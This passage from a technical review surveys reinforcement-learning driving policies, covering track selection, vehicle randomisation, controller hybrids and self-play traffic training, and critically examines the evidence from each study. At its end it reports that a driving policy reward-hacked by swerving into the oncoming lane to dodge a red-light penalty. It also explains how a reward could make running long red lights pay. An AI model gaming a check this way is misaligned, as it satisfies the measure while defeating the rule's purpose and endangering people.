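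In practice, the designer found tracks that happened to favour the second driver, and the first driver learned habits that worked badly even on simple roads. The tracks became simpler over time, and the policy did worse on new tracks than one trained on random tracks. This resembles an error in the designer's reward. A large performance gap between the drivers was supposed to indicate a useful track, but holding back the first driver also produced a large gap.

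### Replaying the tracks where the policy falls short

Jiang and colleagues had more success without a designer. Their method keeps a store of random tracks and returns to those where the policy has the most to gain. The measure for this is *regret*, the best return possible on a track minus the return that the policy earns there. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random, with equal chances, whether to try a new track or replay an old one.
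2. On a new track, let the policy drive and estimate its regret, but don't update the network.
3. On a replayed track, chosen mainly from those with high regret, let the policy drive, update the network and estimate the regret again.
4. Keep the tracks with the highest regret in the store and discard the others.

Nobody knows the best possible return on a random track, but one option is to estimate it with the highest return the policy has ever earned there. The method then subtracts the return the critic now predicts. If the policy once earned 900 points on a track and the critic predicts 600, the difference is 300, and the method will choose that track often. If the critic predicts 890, the difference is only 10.

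The version that skips the update on new tracks beat one that also learned from them, even though it discards half of the driving. In theory, uncurated tracks pull the policy towards what works on average and make it worse at rare cases. Suppose again that 1 per cent of tracks open with a left-hand bend, and that a policy always turns right first. Its average return falls by at most 0.01, but its regret on those few tracks can be as high as 1, so the method would replay them repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues prove that such training minimises the worst-case regret if it reaches an equilibrium, though they can't guarantee that it will.

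The team trained policies for about 5 million steps on closed loops drawn from up to 12 control points, then tested them on 20 layouts copied from Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to draw with 12 points. Policies trained on replayed tracks earned significantly more reward than those trained on uniformly random tracks. They also beat the best published CarRacing policy, with less than 0.25 per cent of its training steps. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) added a preference for tracks unlike those already practised, and the resulting method matched or beat the best competing method on all 20 circuits.

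This is the best evidence on track selection for cars, because the generator cannot produce the test layouts. It is limited as evidence about safety because it reports returns but no crash rates. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes the game as giving a reward for each new piece of road and a small penalty for each time step, but lists no penalty for running wide. Another limit is that the policy gets a bird's-eye picture of its surroundings, which is much more information than most cars have.

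Replay is also limited to the tracks its generator produces. If the generator never produces a track that opens with a left-hand bend, replay can't select one, however it scores tracks.

### Generating usable tracks and replacing exhausted ones

For drones, Green and colleagues concentrated on the track generator. If a program places gates at random positions and angles, many of the tracks are impossible to fly, and a policy learns very little from others. Their program draws the path first, by picking random points in the flying area, keeping them a minimum distance apart and fitting a smooth closed curve (a *spline*) through them. It then places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing along it. If two gates are too close together or one is too near the edge, the program starts again. Every accepted track therefore has at least one smooth route through all its gates.

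The policy trains on 96 of these tracks at once. The program replaces a track when the policy's return on it has stopped changing. It can't use a fixed target score, because the highest possible return differs from track to track and is expensive to compute. Instead, one version of the rule measures the rank correlation ρ between time and return over the last 600 updates. A rising or falling return gives a ρ well away from zero, and a flat one gives a ρ near zero. At each update, the chance of replacing the track is

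p = 1/(1 + 1000ρ²).

The program always replaces the track when ρ = 0. The chance of replacement is 9 per cent when ρ = 0.1 and 0.4 per cent when ρ = 0.5. Over a training run, the program replaced the track about 3,000 times.

A policy's return can be flat on a track it hasn't mastered. In the earlier example, the car always crashed after 5 seconds on one training track in a hundred. Its return there would be constant, so this rule would discard the track where the car most needed to slow down. The replay method could miss that track too, because its estimate relies on the best return so far, and the car has never driven the track well. Wang and colleagues' designer receives less reward for the hardest tenth of its tracks. All three methods save time by avoiding tracks that are currently too hard, so an engineer should check whether the dropped tracks are impossible or only dangerous at the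 policy's usual speed.

Green and colleagues scored each version of their system by dividing success by lap time and averaging over the test tracks. The full system scored 0.165, but only 0.081 with uniformly random gates instead of the spline generator. The replacement rule had a smaller effect. In a simpler version of the system, it raised the score by 10 per cent, to about 0.111, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3 per cent. That version lacked *weight decay*, a small penalty on large network weights. Adding the penalty seems to have helped more than choosing when to replace a track.

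### Why the same method scored 100 and 2.4 per cent

The team tested its policies in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 flights on each from slightly different starting positions. The general policy succeeded on 69.8 per cent of flights, a version that flew mainly by camera on 60.8 per cent, Wang and colleagues' policy on 2.4 per cent, and the single-track policies on 0.0 per cent.

On four well-known tracks, the lap times in seconds were:

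| Track | General policy | *Environment as Policy* | Policy trained on that track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 4.75 | 2.55 |
| BigS | 4.51 | 7.51 | 4.10 |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 4.94 | 2.34 |
| SplitS | 5.14 | crash | 4.70 |

Green and colleagues describe the general policy as 14.52 per cent slower than the specialists, but they calculate each gap as a share of the general policy's own lap time. Measured against the specialists' times, as is usual, the general policy is about 18 per cent slower on average and 37 per cent slower on the Kidney track. The general policy's laps were about 7 per cent longer on real drones than in simulation.

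The difference in test tracks explains much of the gap between the 2.4 per cent and the 100 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for their own policy. They also flew that policy with a real drone, for nine laps on each of their six tracks, all of which were human-designed layouts. Of the 40 later tracks, 31 came from the spline generator that had also produced the general policy's training tracks, so most of the test tracks resembled those the general policy had trained on but were of a kind unfamiliar to Wang and colleagues' policy. The comparison between spline tracks and uniformly random gates has the same weakness, since training on spline tracks should help most on a test made largely of spline tracks.

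The choice of tracks can't fully explain these results. If the three familiar tracks that Wang and colleagues' policy completed were among the 40, flying them reliably would alone have given a success rate of 7.5 per cent. The varied starting positions may have caused some failures. The drones probably differed too. Green and colleagues limited the thrust for this policy, which they say helped it to generalise. Their single-track policies lapped Figure8, BigS and Kidney in 2.3 to 4.1 seconds, while Wang and colleagues' needed 4.3 to 9.2 seconds on tracks of the same names. The lap times listed for Wang and colleagues' method match those in their own article, so part of the newer policy's speed advantage may come from a faster drone.

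Green and colleagues' policy is very likely the better of the two, since it also flew SplitS, where the older one crashed. But the size of its lead, which the team puts at 7.4 times on its combined score, applies only to this mixture of tracks. A fairer test would use layouts that neither method's generator had produced, as Jiang and colleagues did with the Formula One circuits. Success rates from different generators aren't comparable either. The 69.8 per cent here and the 97.4 per cent of Song and colleagues don't show that the older policy generalised better, because its test tracks may simply have been easier. (How many test tracks are enough is a separate question.)

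### Fifteen minutes of practice on the new track

In RoboRacer (formerly F1TENTH), a competition for small model cars, teams race on an unfamiliar track but have some time to practise, so they don't necessarily need a policy that can drive anywhere at first sight. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) therefore aimed for a policy that learns each new track quickly.

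The researchers trained this policy entirely on a physical car, because simulators can be expensive or hard to set up, and randomly varying a simulator's settings can make a policy overcautious. They also trained some policies in simulation for comparison, but none worked on the car. They trained the policy on four tracks in turn, for 40 to 60 minutes in total, and then moved it to a fifth with a new layout and a polished concrete floor that had 30 to 39 per cent less grip than the earlier tracks. This tested whether the policy could adapt to a change in grip as well as layout.

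Training on tracks in sequence risks the forgetting that Green and colleagues saw. It can also leave a network unable to learn. Some of its units stop responding to any input, and these *dead units* no longer contribute to the output. Siegert and colleagues used three countermeasures:

- They reset units that contribute little to the output, a method called continual backpropagation.
- They penalised weights for moving far from their starting values.
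- They kept old driving data but drew on recent data more often.

On the fifth track, the car started with 5,000 stored samples from the earlier tracks. When the team started it with no stored samples, performance collapsed within moments.

After 5 minutes of practice, one of three training runs had matched MAP, a leading conventional controller on this platform. After 10 minutes the three runs matched it on average, and after 15 minutes all three were faster. The table gives the final lap times.

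| Controller | Practice on the new track | Average lap (s) | Slowest lap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller (MPC) | Measurement and basic tuning | 11.50 | 11.68 |
| Conventional controller (MAP) | Measurement and basic tuning | 10.97 | 11.12 |
| Policy trained from scratch | About 50 minutes | 10.62 | 11.74 |
| Policy trained on four tracks in turn | 15 minutes | 10.44 | 10.99 |
| Policy trained on recordings from the four tracks | 15 minutes | 12.13 | 14.06 |

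Earlier training on the four tracks helped. The resulting policy was more consistent and slightly faster than the one trained from scratch, in less than a third of the training time.

The team ran a similar experiment in simulation to check whether the countermeasures against dead units helped. By the end of the four tracks, 60 to 65 per cent of the policy network's units were dead with the countermeasures, compared with just over 70 per cent without them. On the fifth track, the policy with the countermeasures improved its lap from 9.13 seconds after 5 minutes to 8.54 after 15, while the policy without them improved only from 9.50 to 9.22.

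Siegert and colleagues see this as evidence that the share of dead units measures how well a network can adapt, but their other results suggest a weaker link. The policy trained on recordings ended with no dead units, yet it was the slowest at all three times in simulation and the slowest on the real car. A network with few dead units may still be able to learn, but it won't necessarily drive well.

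### One general policy or retraining for each track

Retraining is attractive when mistakes during practice do little harm. A model car can survive many of them, and after 15 minutes the policy has adapted to the actual floor and tyres. But the car has to practise on the new track before it drives well there, and somebody has to watch it. In this study, an operator held down a button while the car drove and released it to stop the car, which also gave the policy a 10-point penalty. The car needed frequent help at first and only occasional help after a few minutes. It also needed a racing line and the track boundaries, as well as grip measurements for each new floor. The study reports the real car's lap times without a crash rate, so they show that it became fast but give little evidence of how safely it drove while learning.

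A racing drone or any car near people must avoid crashing even on its first lap, so it needs a policy that works without practice on that track. The drone results show that broad training can partly meet this need. But a policy that fails on three flights in ten is not safe by any ordinary standard, and Green and colleagues say that safety-critical use would need a provably safe backup controller.

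The evidence for the two aims comes mostly from different vehicles. The redundant gate, Song and colleagues' crash counts, the learned designer's success and the spline generator all come from drone studies. A car policy may be less prone to memorise a path, because a car follows a continuous road edge it can always sense, while a drone steers towards separate gates. For cars, the best results on track selection come from a simple game, and the best results on a physical vehicle come from retraining. None of these studies trained a car policy on generated tracks and then measured its crash rate on unseen real ones.

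The two aims also work well together. Green and colleagues took their general drone policy and trained it further in simulation on one track at a time. On average, it needed only 23 per cent of the updates a new policy would have needed, and its final lap times were equal or better. A team could therefore use a general policy for the first careful laps on a new track, then retrain it if the track allows safe practice or a good simulation exists. However, the retrained policy may no longer be general. Siegert and colleagues deliberately accepted some forgetting when they trained on their final track, so such a car needs retesting on any earlier track it returns to.

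## Varying the vehicle and choosing what the policy observes

A policy can crash on a bend that it has driven thousands of times because the car or the road surface has changed. On a bend with a radius of 30 metres, a car can hold the road at up to 17.6 metres per second if its tyres' friction coefficient is 1.05, but only up to 15.8 if it is 0.85. A car arriving at 25 metres per second needs about 15 metres to brake for the bend on the grippier surface and more than 22 on the other. If the policy brakes on the slippery surface at the point it used on the grippier one, it enters the bend too fast and slides off.

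Changes in mass and steering can also cause crashes. A heavier car with the same brakes takes longer to slow down. If the steering turns the wheels 10 per cent less than the policy commands, the car follows an arc with a radius of about 33 metres instead of 30 and drifts towards the outside of the bend. The reward scores all these crashes below a slower, safe lap, so they are failures of generalisation rather than reward design. Training on more track layouts may not prevent them, since the policy had already trained on this layout.

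### One policy for a range of vehicles

The simplest remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulated vehicle during training:

1. The engineer chooses which properties to vary, such as grip, mass or the response to steering and throttle commands, and sets a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges.
3. The policy drives without receiving the values, and the learning algorithm updates it on the mixture of vehicles.

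A policy that can't tell the vehicles apart has to drive them all the same way. To be safe in the example above, it must take the bend at 15.8 metres per second even on good tyres, which is 10 per cent slower than necessary. As with the one dangerous training track in a hundred, it will learn to slow down only if slippery tyres are common enough in training, or crashes penalised heavily enough, to outweigh the reward for speed.

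A policy that does not observe the car's power and mass can be almost as fast as one that does. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) varied the engine power and mass of one racing car in Gran Turismo 7 between 75 and 125 per cent of their normal values. Within that range, a policy that received only the current observation finished nearly every lap. Its finished laps were about 1 per cent slower than those of a policy that also received the car's power and mass.

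### Inferring the vehicle from recent motion

*Adaptation* is meant to avoid this loss of pace by letting the policy adjust to the vehicle as it drives. Recent commands and the motion that followed them are evidence about the car. For example, if full throttle produces less acceleration than usual, the car is probably heavy or underpowered.

Grooten and colleagues' method, SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), trains two policies together:

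1. An *expert* policy receives the current observation and the car's true specifications. A small network compresses the specifications into 64 numbers, and the expert learns to drive by reinforcement learning.
2. An *adapter* policy receives the current observation and the last 50 pairs of observations and actions instead of the specifications. A second network turns this record into its own 64 numbers, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sets.
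3. The adapter copies the rest of its network from the expert at regular intervals.
4. The adapter drives the car during training, so the data include the consequences of its own mistakes. After training, only the adapter is needed.

An older method, RMA (rapid motor adaptation), does this in two phases. It first trains the expert to completion, then freezes one version of it and trains the adapter to match it. SPARC removes the need to choose a version, but its adapter has to match numbers that keep changing while the expert learns.

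For the main test, the team scored about 500 cars by how unusual they were in properties such as mass, size, weight distribution and wheel radius. They trained policies on the 400 or so most ordinary cars, with nine types of tyre, and held out the 100 or so most unusual, including a racing kart and a large pickup truck. They also didn't use the held-out cars to choose which version of each policy to keep. However, they tested the policies on the same tracks used in training, so the results don't show how well the policies handle new tracks.

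The comparison included a plain policy that received only the current observation, a policy that received the recent record directly, and an "oracle" that received the true specifications even in the test. The published lap-time score divides each lap time by the built-in driver's time in the same car and counts an unfinished lap as 2.0. The table separates the lap-time ratios from the unfinished laps. Its last two columns come from removing the unfinished laps from the published averages, which cover three training runs.

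| Policy | Unusual cars that finished, Grand Valley | Unusual cars that finished, Nürburgring | Relative time of finished laps, Grand Valley | Relative time of finished laps, Nürburgring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.2% | 81.9% | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Recent record | 92.6% | 86.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Oracle | 90.9% | 89.6% | 1.05 | 1.02 |

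SPARC finished with more cars than the plain policy did, but it didn't drive faster. Its average may include slow laps in awkward cars that the plain policy couldn't get round the track at all. But SPARC was also 0.7 per cent slower on a short rallycross track where both policies finished with every car. On the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, it failed with 11 per cent of the unusual cars. Finishing a lap is also weak evidence of safety, because a car can touch a wall and still finish.

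The oracle, which receives the car's true specifications, was the fastest policy on all three tracks with familiar cars, but it failed more often than any other policy with unusual cars on Grand Valley. A likely reason is that a kart's specifications lie far outside the values the oracle received in training, so its network has to extrapolate.

SPARC did better in the experiment that varied one car's power and mass, with tests from 50 to 150 per cent of normal. Outside the training range, SPARC failed to finish one of 960 tests, compared with 8 for RMA and 12 for the plain policy, and the laps it finished were about 1 per cent faster than the plain policy's. Most of the other policies' failures came in light cars with powerful engines.

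A game update in March 2025 changed the physics after the policies had finished training, which provided another test. On Grand Valley with the unusual cars, the plain policy's completion rate fell from 93 to 75 per cent and RMA's from 95 to 82, while SPARC's fell only from 98 to 97. Grooten and colleagues attribute SPARC's small drop to its ability to adapt, but the oracle's rate also fell by only 2 points. Adaptation can't explain the oracle's result, because the oracle receives no record of recent motion and the specifications don't describe the new physics. The results also include only one figure for each policy, with no measure of how much training runs vary.

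Adaptation works less well at the start of a drive and after a sudden change. SPARC's record is empty when an episode begins, and gentle driving on a straight reveals little about tyre grip. A policy might therefore not detect a slippery surface until the car starts to slide.

### Inputs that describe the road instead of the place

What a policy observes affects whether its skills transfer to another track. If it is given the car's map coordinates, it can memorise a steering angle and speed for each place on the training track. On another track, the same coordinates may lie on a different bend or inside a wall. Observing the distance travelled round the lap allows the same memorisation.

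Distances to the track edges (like the range readings in *Formula RL*) and the curvature of the road ahead are safer inputs, but a policy may still recognise places from the shape of the walls.

Scaling an input by a property of the whole track can give the policy different values for the same bend on different tracks. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, trained a policy to steer a simulated electric car along a given path at up to 8 metres per second. The policy receives the path's curvature divided by the maximum curvature on that path. A bend with a radius of 20 metres therefore gives 0.45 on the training path, but 1.0 on a path where it is the sharpest bend. Dividing by a fixed value would avoid this problem.

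The policy also needs to observe the road far enough ahead. Sabaa and Emam's first version received the curvature and target speed only at the car's current position. Adding both values at 5, 15 and 30 metres ahead reduced its typical distance from the training path from 46 to 31 centimetres.

### Following a planned path

A policy can set the steering and throttle directly, or it can leave part of the work to conventional software. That software might plan the path, as in TC-Driver, or it might also calculate the steering.

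In Ghignone, Baumann and Magno's *TC-Driver* (2023), a planner computes a racing line for the track. The policy receives the next 20 points of the line, spaced 20 centimetres apart and given relative to the car, along with the car's motion and ten laser range readings. It outputs a steering angle and a target speed. For comparison, the team trained a policy with the same reward and inputs, but without the 20 points. Both policies also received the car's progress along the reference path, so either could have memorised places on the training track.

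Each policy trained for 500,000 steps on one track, with a new friction value in every episode. The values averaged 1.049, with a standard deviation of 0.0375. The team then tested the policies on the same track with friction averaging 0.2 lower, more than five standard deviations below the training average.

The third competitor was a *model predictive controller* (MPC). An MPC uses a physical model of the car to predict its motion over the next few seconds, finds the commands that minimise an objective function, applies the first command and repeats the calculation. This MPC's model used the original friction value throughout.

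The table gives the share of laps that ended in a crash, with the average time of completed laps in brackets. The policies had not been trained on the three named tracks, where friction was normal.

| Test | MPC | Policy without planned path | TC-Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training track, low friction | 80.5% (10.1 s) | 73.5% (11.1 s) | 2.5% (10.8 s) |
| Autodrome | 0% (46.5 s) | 96% (52.6 s) | 8% (59.0 s) |
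| Catalunya | 0% (41.5 s) | 95.5% (46.9 s) | 59.5% (53.0 s) |
| Oschersleben | 0% (25.9 s) | 100% | 94% (34.6 s) |
| Physical one-tenth-scale car, new track | not tested | 100% | 10% (20.3 s) |

The 20 points, not domain randomisation, explain the difference between the two learned policies, because both trained with randomisation. The points helped even at friction values that neither policy had trained on. The team didn't train a version without randomisation, so how much it contributed is unclear. The policy without the points was also a fairly weak baseline, because its ten range readings were 27 degrees apart and gave it a poor view of the road ahead.

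Ghignone and colleagues deliberately chose a friction change that would make the MPC fail, so the low-friction result doesn't show that learned policies are generally more robust than MPC. They point out that an MPC can also learn to correct its model. With the right friction value, the MPC never crashed on the new tracks. TC-Driver's completed laps there were 27 to 34 per cent slower, although it needed only 0.27 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 11 milliseconds for the MPC.

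Even with the planned path, TC-Driver also crashed on some new tracks. The team suggests that this was partly because of fast left-right combinations, which the training track lacked. In 20 runs on the physical car, half in each direction, TC-Driver crashed twice. That is encouraging for a policy trained entirely in simulation, but TC-Driver, like Leng and colleagues' policy, depends on a map, a precomputed racing line and accurate position tracking. An error in any of these could send the car along the wrong path, even if the policy drives well.

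### Setting the priorities of a conventional controller

A policy can have even less direct control. In Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues' *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), an MPC drives a simulated full-sized race car, and the policy only adjusts the MPC's priorities. Fifty times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. A planner supplies the path and speed that the car should follow over the next 2.6 seconds.
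2. The policy chooses seven weights for the MPC's cost. Five apply to errors in position, heading, speed and acceleration, and two to abrupt use of the controls.
3. The MPC finds the motion with the lowest weighted cost, within limits on steering, engine power, braking and grip.
4. The car carries out the first command.

The weights determine whether the MPC accepts a position error or a speed error when it can't avoid both. For example, the car might have to either run 0.2 metres wide at the target speed or stay on the line and go 1 metre per second too slowly. If the weights are 50 for squared position error and 1 for squared speed error, the penalty is 50 × 0.04 = 2 for running wide and 1 for slowing down, so the MPC slows the car down. If the position weight is 10, the penalty for running wide is only 0.4, so the MPC keeps the car at the target speed and lets it run wide.

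A bad choice of weights can make the car follow its path poorly, but the policy can't make the MPC exceed its limits. This protection depends on how accurately the MPC models the car. The team tested how well the system handles errors in that model by simulating the car's tyres and aerodynamics in more detail than the model does.

The policy observes recent speeds and turning rates, the size of recent errors, and the target speed and curvature ahead, but not track coordinates. The recent errors matter because they can show where the MPC's model is wrong. A policy trained with PPO had a return of −38 on Monza, the training track. The return was −82 without the recent errors and −74 without the target speed and curvature ahead.

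The solver inside the MPC can also calculate how the planned motion would change if a weight changed slightly. Zarrouki and colleagues trained policies on these calculations alone, on driving experience alone (PPO), and on driving experience guided by these calculations. Adding the calculations roughly halved the driving experience needed. They then tested the policies on two new tracks with no further training. Returns here are negative, and 0 would be perfect.

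| Training method | Monza (training track) | Laguna Seca | Suzuka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver calculations only | −81.9 | −120.6 | −194.2 |
| PPO | −38.3 | −43.7 | −85.8 |
| PPO with hints (best version on Monza) | −33.2 | −40.5 | −73.5 |

The ranking stayed the same on both new tracks, which suggests that the policies had learned more than a schedule of weights for Monza. But the return measures how closely and smoothly the car follows its planned path and speed, not lap time or crashes. Every step lowers the return, and the extra penalty for leaving the track applies only in training. A test drive that ended early could have a better return than a complete one, so the returns alone can't show that the car stayed on the road.

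The comparison on the new tracks, Laguna Seca and Suzuka, also leaves out the most useful alternative, an MPC with fixed weights. On Monza, weights set by a human expert gave a return of −994, and the car was 17 centimetres from its path on average, compared with 3.5 centimetres with PPO. Each learned policy in the table comes from a single training run in simulation.

This design limits how much a policy can improve lap time, because the planner sets the speeds and the policy mainly controls how closely the car follows them.

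### When the new path is easier than the training path

Sabaa and Emam's policy followed new paths more accurately than its training path, but the new paths were all gentler, so this result may overstate how well the policy generalises. The training path was an S-bend with a radius of 9 metres at its tightest point. The sharpest bends on the 30 random test paths had radii of 12 to 48 metres, and the other two test paths were a lane change and a chicane. The policy controlled steering and acceleration directly, and the team compared it with an MPC and two simpler controllers. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the path in metres, which gives large errors extra weight.

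| Controller | S-bend (training path) | Lane change | Chicane | 30 random paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.474 | 0.112 | 0.135 | 0.163 |
| Learned policy | 0.314 | 0.197 | 0.189 | 0.256 |
| Stanley (geometric steering rule) | 1.666 | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.304 |
| State feedback | 1.155 | 0.198 | 0.451 | 0.375 |

The policy was the most accurate controller on its training path, but the MPC was more accurate on every new path. The Stanley controller was by far the worst on the S-bend, yet it was more accurate than the policy on the lane change and the chicane. On the random paths the policy was more accurate than Stanley and never left the permitted corridor, while Stanley left it once. Sabaa and Emam therefore claim that the policy generalises without failure, but not that it outperforms the other controllers.

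The policy's lead on the S-bend also depended on how the team had tuned the MPC. When they tried 30 other sets of weights, the most accurate one had an error of 0.309 metres, slightly smaller than the policy's, and used less energy.

The policy did outperform the MPC under some conditions that the MPC's model left out. On slopes of up to 3 degrees, the policy's error stayed at about 0.31 metres, while the MPC's rose from 0.474 to 0.524. In a simulator with tyre slip, which was absent from training, the policy's error was 0.473 metres and the MPC's was 0.560. A further 100,000 training steps in that simulator reduced the policy's error to 0.273. But when the car started at 8 metres per second, its tyres went beyond the range in which the simulator's tyre model is valid, and both the policy and the MPC lost control.

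## Training for road traffic by self-play

On an empty track, a policy only has to stay on the road and complete the lap quickly. Traffic makes both the reward and the training distribution harder to design. A car on a public road must stop at red lights, give way and keep to its lane, even when breaking the rule would save time and cause no accident. A policy will learn such a rule only if the reward includes a term for it or if following it prevents collisions. It might learn to stop at red lights at a busy junction just by avoiding collisions, but at an empty junction it gains nothing by stopping unless the reward penalises driving on.

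The other drivers are also part of the training distribution. A simulator can replay recorded traffic, but recorded cars don't react to the policy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained some policies entirely against recordings. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenarios with recorded traffic, and in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the policy drove all the vehicles.

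In *self-play*, the policy being trained also drives the other vehicles, so the traffic reacts to it and becomes more skilful as it does. But the copies of the policy can settle on customs that people don't share. Suppose two cars meet where a side road joins a main road, and each earns 1 point for getting through and loses 1 for a crash. Both earn 1 whether the rule is that the main-road car goes first or that the side-road car does, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the human custom. A policy that learned to go first from the side road would pull out in front of a human driver on the main road. The crash would score worse than waiting, so this is a generalisation failure, and it would never appear in tests against copies.

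### How GIGAFLOW creates its traffic

The largest published experiment of this kind comes from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe GIGAFLOW, the system mentioned earlier for its nuPlan score, which trains one policy for every road user. Its simulator sets up and runs each world as follows:

1. It picks one of 128 maps. These are stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight maps from the CARLA simulator, which have 136 kilometres of lanes between them.
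2. It places between 1 and 150 vehicles at random. Their lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres, so the smallest take up about as much space as a pedestrian. Top speed, acceleration limits and the response to steering and throttle also vary.
3. It gives each vehicle a destination and up to three waypoints on the way.
4. It draws a random duration for each traffic light's signals and removes some lights. In 20 per cent of episodes no lights work at all.
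5. It makes up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The learning algorithm ignores these drivers' own experience, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to drive like them.
6. Every 0.3 seconds, the network chooses a change in acceleration and steering for each vehicle, and PPO updates the network from the results.

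Most driving is uneventful, so the network learns little from it. The algorithm therefore discards about 80 per cent of the recorded steps, keeping those that turned out noticeably better or worse than the critic had predicted. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on eight GPUs.

The small "pedestrians" still move like cars because all road users share one model of vehicle motion. *SHRED* (2026) criticises this and trains vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with separate dynamics and rewards.

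### Random reward weights as inputs

GIGAFLOW's reward has nine parts. The main ones are:

- Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1 point.
- A collision costs a + 0.1v points, where v is the speed in metres per second and a is a random weight between 0 and 3.
- Leaving the road costs between 0 and 3 points.
- Crossing a stop line at a red light costs between 0 and 1 point.
- Hard braking, fast cornering and jerky driving each cost up to 0.1 points per step.

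Smaller reward terms cover lane position, direction, forward speed, reversing and time. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for most of the weights for each driver and gives them to the policy as inputs. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with a = 0 loses 1 point, the value of one waypoint, while a driver with a = 3 loses 4. The same network therefore has to learn both reckless and careful driving, and an engineer can make it drive carefully after training by setting those inputs.

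Each driver receives its own weights and vehicle properties but not those of the others. In effect, the policy has full information about its own car and drives in randomised traffic, whereas in ordinary domain randomisation the policy isn't given its own car's properties.

Random weights create variety only if the policy responds to them. Sisask et al., who built a similar system, checked this in their training data. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 on the scale of 0 to 1, compared with the 19 per cent expected from random pairing. Drivers whose weight for leaving the road was above 0.25 all avoided the road edge equally well, so a larger penalty would probably have made no difference. Only below that level did the weight affect how well they stayed on the road.

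The effect of GIGAFLOW's red-light penalty depends on how long lights stay red in training. The discount factor is 0.999 per step. Suppose a car at a red light can still earn 4 points later in its trip. Waiting 10 seconds delays those points by 33 steps and reduces their value by about 0.13, far less than the maximum red-light penalty of 1. Waiting two minutes would reduce it by 1.3, so a driver who knew the light would stay red that long would earn more by running it. The reward still has this flaw, but the team limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, which gave the policy no chance to learn to exploit it. The policy can't observe how long a light will last, and the team found that it also waited at the longer lights in its tests.

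### Benchmark scores and 3 million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. On three sets of CARLA routes, it scored 92 to 99 out of 100, compared with 83 to 92 for the best hand-written driver in the team's own runs. On nuPlan, it scored 1.6 points more than the best rival. On Waymax, a simulator that starts from real scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it scored 99.2 on a measure the team devised from distance, collisions and leaving the road, while the best rival scored at most 94.3.

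The policy was trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so only nuPlan and Waymax test it on unseen ones. The scenes in those two tests came from real recordings, but a simple car-following formula controlled the other vehicles' speed, so the traffic was less humanlike than the paper's abstract suggests.

The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team reviewed these collisions itself and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, the policy's car was already overlapping something at the start, or a simulated car swerved into it. The team published videos of the collisions.

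The best-known result is that the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres, on average, between incidents, where an incident means a collision or leaving the road. The paper mentions for reference that Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and that one study of San Francisco found a crash every 24,800. The conditions of the test were much easier than real traffic:

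- Careful copies of the same policy drove all 50 vehicles in each world.
- The team removed the random variation in vehicle motion and used CARLA's standard traffic lights.
- The policy made 15 decisions a second, up from about three in training.
- Each vehicle appeared to the others 10 centimetres larger on every side than it was, which gave them a safety margin.

The result shows that the policy almost never crashes into copies of itself on familiar roads, but not how often it would crash when driving among people.

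### Training on the map of one city

Sisask et al. (August 2026) used self-play to train a policy to drive a real car in Tartu. They trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and had 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

They trained two networks. The first, called Deep Sets, encodes each nearby object separately, keeps the largest value of each feature across objects, and has a memory of earlier steps. The second is a Transformer, which can relate each object to all the others but receives only the current time step. Each network has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as GIGAFLOW, and trained for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. Deep Sets runs faster, so it collected 630 years of driving, while the Transformer collected 57.

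The table gives the CARLA driving scores, with the percentage of the route completed in brackets.

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 testing routes | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

The Transformer got much further along the routes, but it committed more infractions, so its driving scores were no better overall.

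Even these scores depended on multiplying each training vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy could not see. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, where the car responds to commands in a more complicated way, and they made no meaningful progress. GIGAFLOW varied similar factors but gave them to the policy as inputs. The Tartu team also had to limit tyre grip, because early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds.

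### Red lights and stop signs

The team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84 per cent of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training reward penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. The team believes this difference explains these violations, so they are weak evidence of whether the policy respects red lights.

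The other 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. In the simulator, the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The policy moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and avoided the penalty.

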